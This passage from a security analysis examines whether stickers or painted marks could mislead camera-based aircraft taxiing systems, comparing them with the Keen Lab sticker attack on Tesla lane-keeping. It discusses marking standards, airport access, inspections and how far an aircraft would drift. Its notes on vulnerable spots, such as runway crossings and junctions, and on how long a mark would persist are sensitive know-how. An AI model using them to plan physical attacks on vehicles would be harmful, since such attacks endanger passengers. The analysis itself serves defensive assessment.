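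These accidents involved darkness, rain or fog, confusing airport layouts, and mistakes by several people. They show that airports can have misleading markings without sabotage and that trained crews sometimes follow them, but not how often paint causes errors. Most such errors probably end when a pilot notices and stops.

### How much an absence of reports can show

The lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds. An attack enters the record only if a vulnerable vehicle passes the marks, the marks work, and someone recognizes afterward what happened. Few aircraft taxi automatically, so a vulnerable one would seldom pass marks at an airport. Many cars steer themselves on roads, but an attack on one is hard to recognize afterward.

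Suppose that marks on roads had misled 100 cars and that each case had a 1% chance of being recognized and reported. The probability of having no report at all would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Even after 100 successful attacks, the record would be empty more than a third of the time. These numbers are hypothetical, but it is plausible that an attack would rarely be recognized, because stickers leave no trace of tampering in the car's software, most drivers would correct a small swerve without reporting it, and an investigator could mistake the marks for ordinary road wear.

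A similar calculation shows that the airport trials can rule out little. If an event has probability p in each hour of testing, the probability that it never happens in 500 hours is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.006. So even if misleading paint never affected Optimate in its 500 hours, the true rate could plausibly be as high as once every 167 hours. The calculation generously assumes that the hours are independent and the test conditions typical. It also covers only accidental errors. Test hours without errors are even weaker evidence about attacks, because attackers choose their time and place.

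Official data on cars also has gaps. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that a Reuters investigation had exposed "dangerous gaps" in NHTSA's data on autonomous vehicles. The letter also accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics. It concerns safety claims in general, not road markings, but a regulator that lacks complete data on ordinary crashes is unlikely to notice a few marks placed deliberately on a road.

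Recorded failures are more informative than the absence of attacks. The Mountain View crash is only one case, but it shows that a production system could lose a worn line, mistake two real lines for the edges of a lane and follow them until it crashed. Comparable evidence for taxiing would have to include the camera images, other sensor readings and pavement condition for each time a vehicle left its line or a pilot intervened. Without those records, an investigator could not tell whether a misleading mark or a steering fault was responsible.

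## Taxiway markings, airport access and room for error

Conditions on a taxiway mostly favor the aircraft. The centerline has fewer gaps than a road's lane lines, few people are allowed near it, and an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s drifts slowly enough for an attentive pilot to intervene. These advantages shrink at runway crossings and junctions, at higher speeds and on narrow taxiways.

### A continuous yellow line

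*Standards for Airport Markings* (2020), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), specifies a yellow centerline 15 or 30 cm wide for every taxiway. The line is continuous except at holding-position markings, which show pilots where to stop, and at the boundary of the area that air traffic controllers manage. Annex 14, the international standard from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, similarly requires a yellow line at least 15 cm wide that is continuous except at holding positions.

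A broken lane line on a US highway, by contrast, usually has 3 m of paint followed by a 9 m gap. A lane detector therefore has to accept interrupted lines, which may help explain why Tesla's so readily detected a line from a few stickers. A taxiing system could be stricter because the centerline it follows is continuous. One of the simulated failures that Julian and colleagues found also depended on gaps between dashes, which a continuous line doesn't have.

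Color, width and contrast could also help software recognize the real line. On concrete and other pale pavement, the FAA strongly recommends a black border around the centerline, generally at least 15 cm wide, and requires one on routes that aircraft use in low visibility. A white strip 1 cm wide, like the stickers in the Tesla attack, would have the wrong color and width and no border.

A rule based on these features would still reject some real lines. Airports can leave the border off markings on new, dark asphalt for up to two years. Where frost lifts the pavement, they may paint a marking as narrow stripes with bare gaps between them. The Stanford version of TaxiNet could not apply such a rule, because its software discards the color and most of the border before the network receives the image.

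Taxiways also have yellow markings besides the centerline. Where pilots might mistake the edge of the usable pavement, airports mark it with two parallel yellow lines, each at least 15 cm wide. Over the last 45.7 m before a runway holding position, they add yellow dashes 2.7 m long on both sides of the centerline as a warning. A network therefore has to learn to distinguish lines that accompany the centerline from lines that mark the edge. The simulated aircraft that steered toward a side stripe failed at a similar task.

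The FAA also tries to keep misleading marks off the pavement. Airports must physically remove old markings, because painted-over ones can remain visible and have sometimes misled pilots. They must clear a rectangle larger than the marking, so that its shape doesn't remain as a clean patch. The FAA bars tape as a temporary marking, and it bars reflective road tape from aircraft areas because loose pieces can damage aircraft. Airport staff therefore have a reason to remove tape that would attract no attention on a road, even if they don't suspect an attack.

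### Runways interrupt the line

Most breaks in a taxiway centerline are much shorter than the gap that Keen Lab's stickers bridged. A runway holding-position marking has four yellow lines and three spaces, each 30 cm wide, so it interrupts the centerline for about 2.1 m. An aircraft at 5 m/s crosses that distance in 0.4 seconds.

The break is longer on taxiways up to 10.5 m wide, where a painted sign with the runway's number sits on the centerline just before the holding position. In 2019 the FAA removed the short piece of centerline between the sign and the holding-position marking to match Annex 14.

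A runway can leave a much larger gap. Where a taxiway meets the end of a runway, the centerline normally stops at the runway's edge. Where a taxi route crosses a runway, the FAA says the line "may continue" to the other side, so an airport can leave the crossing without a yellow line. Many runways are about 45 m wide, and an aircraft at 5 m/s takes nine seconds to cross one. If the line does continue, it breaks for most of the runway's own markings. On routes for very low visibility, the line continues across most runway markings.

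A runway crossing without a yellow line is the closest airport equivalent of the unmarked road intersection. It may be harder for a camera-based system, because the runway's own white markings run across the aircraft's path. A related case comes from Fremont and colleagues' simulations, where TaxiNet veered off at a crossing while steering an aircraft along a runway. No published test covers an aircraft that crosses a runway from one taxiway to another.

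At an airport with a control tower, the crossing also has a protection that the Tesla lacked, because the aircraft has to stop at the holding position until a controller clears it to proceed. A crew that has just received this clearance is presumably looking outside, and the aircraft starts from a standstill.

### Junctions offer several correct lines

A second line that leads away from the first is suspicious on a straight taxiway but normal at a junction. The FAA's *Airport Design* (2024) limits new taxiway junctions to three exits (left, right and straight ahead), because complex junctions confuse pilots and can lead them onto a runway by mistake. Older junctions may have more exits until the airport rebuilds them.

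A camera alone cannot determine which of these lines to follow, because all of them are genuine yellow centerlines and the right one depends on where the aircraft is going. At a confusing junction, an airport can mark a preferred route with a wider line, but this doesn't help an aircraft that has to go another way.

Some junctions have no painted path for a turn. An aircraft's main wheels cut the corner when it turns, so the inside of the curve needs extra pavement. Where there is enough, the centerline curves through the turn and the pilot keeps the cockpit above it. Otherwise, the lines run straight through the junction, and the pilot has to steer the cockpit wide of the marked line and pick up the next one by eye. A system that only tracks paint would have no line to follow during the turn.

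A marking that would look wrong on a straight taxiway could look plausible at a junction. This is an inference from the geometry, since the TaxiNet studies tested tracking along a runway, not choosing between branches.

### Fences, badges and daily inspections

Anyone can walk up to most roads, but at US airports with airline service, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the airport operators control who enters the area where aircraft move. Official figures show that this control is imperfect, but they are hard to interpret.

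In a 2011 report, the TSA counted 1,388 perimeter breaches at about 450 airports since 2001, according to Carrier Management (2015). That is roughly 140 a year, or one every three years at an average airport. CNN (2016) reported a far higher figure of about 2,500 breaches a year, based on TSA data for 2009 to 2015, and the number seemed to be rising. At 2,500 a year, an average airport would have between five and six.

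The higher of the two counts is about 18 times the lower, mainly because it also includes incidents at access points such as doors and gates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analyzed similar data in *Aviation Security*, which warns that its event categories include some incidents unrelated to perimeters or access and may leave out some that are related. The GAO had found in 2009 that airports did not report every incident.

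TSA's coverage is also uneven. From fiscal 2009 to 2015, it carried out its main type of vulnerability assessment at 81 of 437 commercial airports, and most of those 81 were large. Smaller airports had incidents too. KSL, reporting on the airports that TSA often left out, cited more than 1,670 breaches since 2009.

The figures are also old. A commentary in TribLive says nobody has collected comprehensive data since a 2015 report. It suggests that breaches have become rarer, citing how few the media report, but that is weak evidence because most breaches probably never make the news.

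None of these totals shows how many people reached a taxiway or altered one. They also provide little information about staff who are allowed to be there. The GAO reports that TSA and the FBI consider insiders one of the most pressing concerns in aviation security. The fence makes access much rarer than on a road, but no published figure shows how much rarer.

Inspection is the second barrier. Federal rules for US airports with scheduled airline service normally require the operator to inspect the airfield every day, and again after unusual events such as storms or accidents. The FAA lets airports paint a small identifying number in a corner of each painted sign or similar marking to make the daily check easier.

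If inspectors came once every 24 hours and always noticed a new mark, a mark that appeared at a random time would last 12 hours on average. At a busy airport, dozens or hundreds of aircraft could pass it in that time. Inspectors might also miss a faint strip, because they look for worn paint, debris and broken pavement. Still, few roads are inspected this often.

### Checking the line against the route

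Tencent Keen Security Lab thought the car should recognize oncoming lanes, but a taxiway has none because aircraft use the same centerline in both directions. An equivalent check for taxiways would compare the line in the camera image with the route the aircraft is supposed to take.

Three sources of information could support this check, and each can be missing:

- **The taxi clearance.** A controller tells the crew which taxiways to use. This can expose a wrong turn, but a clearance doesn't specify where on the pavement the aircraft should be, so it cannot reveal a 3 m drift. Airports without a working control tower issue no clearances, and controllers generally don't direct traffic on the parts of an apron outside their area.
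- **The airport map.** A map shows where each centerline should be and how it curves. It can be wrong after construction or when the airport temporarily changes a route.
- **The satellite position.** GPS is unaffected by paint, but its signal can fail or suffer interference, and terminal buildings can block or reflect it.

The map shows where the line should be, and the satellite position shows where the aircraft is. Software needs both, and their errors add up.

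Suppose a false line lies 3 m to one side of the real one, the map is exact, and the satellite position has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 m. If the software raises an alarm when the line-based and satellite positions differ by more than 2 m, it will catch the false line in 84% of readings and raise a false alarm in 4.6% of readings on a real line. With a standard deviation of 3 m, the false alarm rate rises to about 50%, which makes the check useless. These error sizes are hypothetical. Averaging several readings would help only partly, because satellite errors tend to persist from one reading to the next.

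The check is stronger against a wrong branch, since the distance between two diverging lines keeps growing. If one line goes straight on and the other follows a curve of radius R, then after a distance s along the taxiway they are about

s² / (2R)

apart. In a tight turn with a radius of 30 m, the lines are 3 m apart after about 13 m. A high-speed exit, which lets aircraft leave a runway quickly, has a standard radius of 457 m. There the lines need about 52 m to separate by 3 m. A position check would therefore expose a wrong turn quickly at a sharp bend but much later on a gentle one, and the aircraft is likely to be moving faster on the gentle one.

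TaxiNet in its basic form has none of this information, whereas Boeing's later taxiing system has a map and a planned route.

### How far the wheels are from the edge

The FAA sorts aircraft into taxiway design groups by the width of their main landing gear and the distance from the cockpit to that gear. For each group it sets a taxiway width and an edge safety margin, which is the distance between the outer main wheels and the pavement edge when the aircraft is centered.

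| Design groups | Taxiway width | Edge safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | 7.6 m | 1.5 m |
| 2A and 2B | 10.7 m | 2.3 m |
| 3 and 4 | 15.2 m | 3.0 m |
| 5 and 6 | 22.9 m | 4.3 m |

The margins apply to the widest landing gear in each group, so many aircraft have more room. The smallest margin is 1.5 m, which Fremont and colleagues report is also the limit Boeing set for its taxiing system. A small aircraft that stayed within that limit would therefore just keep its wheels on the narrowest standard taxiway.

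Most TaxiNet studies allow far larger errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues counted a failure only when the aircraft was 8 m from the centerline, and Chakraborty and Bansal only at 10 m. On the narrowest taxiways, the pavement ends 3.8 m from the centerline, so an aircraft would have left it long before either limit. Even on the widest taxiways, the outer wheels of the widest aircraft reach the pavement edge when the aircraft is 4.3 m off the centerline. The failure rates in those studies therefore understate how often the same paths would take an aircraft off a standard taxiway.

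Ordinary estimation errors already use up much of the space. The aircraft needed a limit of 1.9 m to pass the *SAVER* noise test, and that limit is wider than the smallest margin.

The FAA bases its margins on how far aircraft normally wander. In 2011 it cut the margin for the largest aircraft from 20 to 15 feet (6.1 to 4.6 m), citing studies of how Boeing 747s strayed from the centerline at three airports (FAA, 2011). The current figure is 14 feet. Those studies measured pilots who were trying to follow the correct line, so they provide no evidence about an aircraft that steadily follows a wrong one.

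An aircraft that leaves the pavement may escape serious harm, because the graded strip beyond the edge has to support an occasional aircraft in dry conditions without structural damage to it. The standard clearance between a wingtip and a fixed object is at least 6.1 m on a taxiway and 4.6 m on the slower lanes near parking stands. If one aircraft strayed 3 m, its wheels would therefore leave a narrow taxiway before its wing hit anything. A car that crosses its lane line may meet oncoming traffic. The worst outcome for an aircraft is to follow a wrong line onto an active runway, where the margin at the pavement's edge offers no protection.

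### A brief error and a lasting one

The Stanford steering rule, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, can be used to estimate how quickly an aircraft would use up its margin. At the 5 m/s speed and 5 m wheelbase that Katz and colleagues use, the heading changes by about φ degrees each second when φ is small.

Suppose the network's estimate of the cross-track error is wrong by a constant amount e, so that it returns p + e. If the steering updates continuously, the rule and the equations of motion combine into

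p″ + 0.44p′ + 0.065(p + e) = 0,

where p′ is the sideways speed and p″ the sideways acceleration. (The factor 0.065 is 0.74 × 5 × π/180, which converts degrees into sideways motion.) When the aircraft has settled, p′ and p″ are zero, which leaves p = −e. A lasting error of 3 m therefore moves the aircraft 3 m off the line, where it stays.

An error that ends sooner has a much smaller effect. The table gives the largest deviation for an aircraft that starts on the centerline and aligned with it.

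| Duration of the 3 m error | Distance traveled during it | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 m | 0.3 m |
| 2.4 s | 12 m | 0.7 m |
| 5.2 s | 26 m | 1.5 m |
| 10 s | 50 m | 2.4 m |
| Lasting | – | 3.0 m |

The second row uses an error lasting 12 m, the distance over which Jing and colleagues measured the false lane from their stickers. After the error ends, the aircraft keeps drifting for another three seconds, peaks at 0.73 m, which is within the smallest margin, and then returns to the line. The peak deviation is proportional to the shift in the estimate, so a mark visible for only 12 m would have to cause a shift of about 6.2 m to push the aircraft 1.5 m off course.

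If the error lasts, the aircraft is 1.5 m off the centerline after about six seconds and 2.3 m off after just under ten, and it eventually settles at 3 m. At that offset, the outer wheels of the widest aircraft would be off the pavement on taxiways for groups 1 and 2, almost exactly at the edge for groups 3 and 4, and 1.3 m inside it for groups 5 and 6. The times apply only to a small aircraft with a 5 m wheelbase, as a larger one would respond differently. The final 3 m doesn't depend on the wheelbase, provided the steering remains stable.

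A lasting error in the heading estimate has a similar result. The aircraft settles where the two terms of the rule cancel out, which is 0.44/0.74, or about 0.6 m, off the line for each degree of error. A 5° error therefore puts it about 3 m off. Heading errors matter because TaxiNet was often worse at estimating heading than position. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured an average heading error of 7.86°, which would move this aircraft 4.7 m off the line if the error always pointed the same way, though that is unlikely.

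Nobody has tested these results on an aircraft. They do not account for any steering limit and are based on continuous updates. A short error would have a somewhat larger effect at the Stanford system's rate of one picture a second.

By this calculation, the duration of the error caused by a false line matters more than its size. A few stickers that the aircraft soon passes would cause a small swerve. They become dangerous if the swerve takes the aircraft to where the network starts to follow another line, such as an edge marking or the wrong branch of a junction. The aircraft can then stay off course long after the stickers have gone out of view, as the Tesla did when it followed a real painted line.

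### How long a pilot has

A driver takes 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react, and by then a car in a firm but ordinary turn is 2.2 to 2.7 m off its path. In the same time, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a lasting 3 m error would be only 0.12 to 0.15 m off its line.

Higher speed reduces this advantage. In the equations above, the shape of the path depends on the distance traveled, so a faster aircraft follows the same path in less time. The deviation reaches 1.5 m after about 31 m of travel, which takes six seconds at 5 m/s but 2.4 seconds at 25 knots (about 13 m/s). After 1.20 to 1.35 seconds at 25 knots, the aircraft is 0.6 to 0.7 m off the line.

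The reaction time also starts only when the pilot notices the drift. A car swerving toward oncoming traffic is easy to notice, but this aircraft never turns more than about 3.5° away from the line. The pilot of a large aircraft cannot see the main wheels and would have to judge the drift from the line ahead.

A pilot might notice when the aircraft is 0.5 m off the centerline, react after 1.35 seconds, then brake at 2 m/s² without correcting the steering. At 5 m/s, the aircraft stops about 1.3 m from the line, within the smallest margin. At 25 knots, braking takes 41 m and the aircraft ends up about 3.8 m from the line, farther than the 3 m it would have reached if nobody had intervened. At that speed, the pilot has to steer back as well as brake.

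With no pilot aboard, someone may supervise the aircraft remotely. That person may have a narrower view than a pilot and more than one aircraft to watch. If video and command delays total one second, the aircraft in the 5 m/s example stops 1.6 m from the line, just beyond the smallest margin. These figures are illustrative because no published study has measured how pilots or remote supervisors respond when a taxiing system follows a false line.

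If nobody is watching, the aircraft depends on its own checks. Stopping is a more reasonable response on a taxiway than on a highway, where a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. But the software has to detect the problem first, and stopping on an active runway would create a new danger.

### Do the rules cover a mark on the pavement?

The FAA's marking and design standards are written for pilots and describe the centerline as visual guidance for a person, who can tell a strip of tape from a painted line. Compliance is generally voluntary, but it is mandatory for projects with certain federal funding and is one accepted way to meet the airport certification rules. Uniform markings also help a camera-based system, but an aircraft developer cannot assume that every airport has them.

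The aircraft security standard DO-326A and its European counterpart, ED-202A, set out a process for protecting aircraft against "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". The term includes malware and data tampering, but its definition excludes physical attacks. A sticker on a taxiway changes no software or data in the aircraft, and the camera records it correctly, so a developer could reasonably conclude that these standards don't require analyzing such an attack.

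EASA's 2024 machine learning guidance offers a better basis. In it, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to identify security risks specific to machine learning. Adversarial examples are a well-known risk of this kind, so the wording seems broad enough to include marks in the camera's view. But a general duty to identify risks is much weaker than a required test. To require one, a regulator would have to decide which marks to include, how long they stay in view and how far the aircraft may stray.
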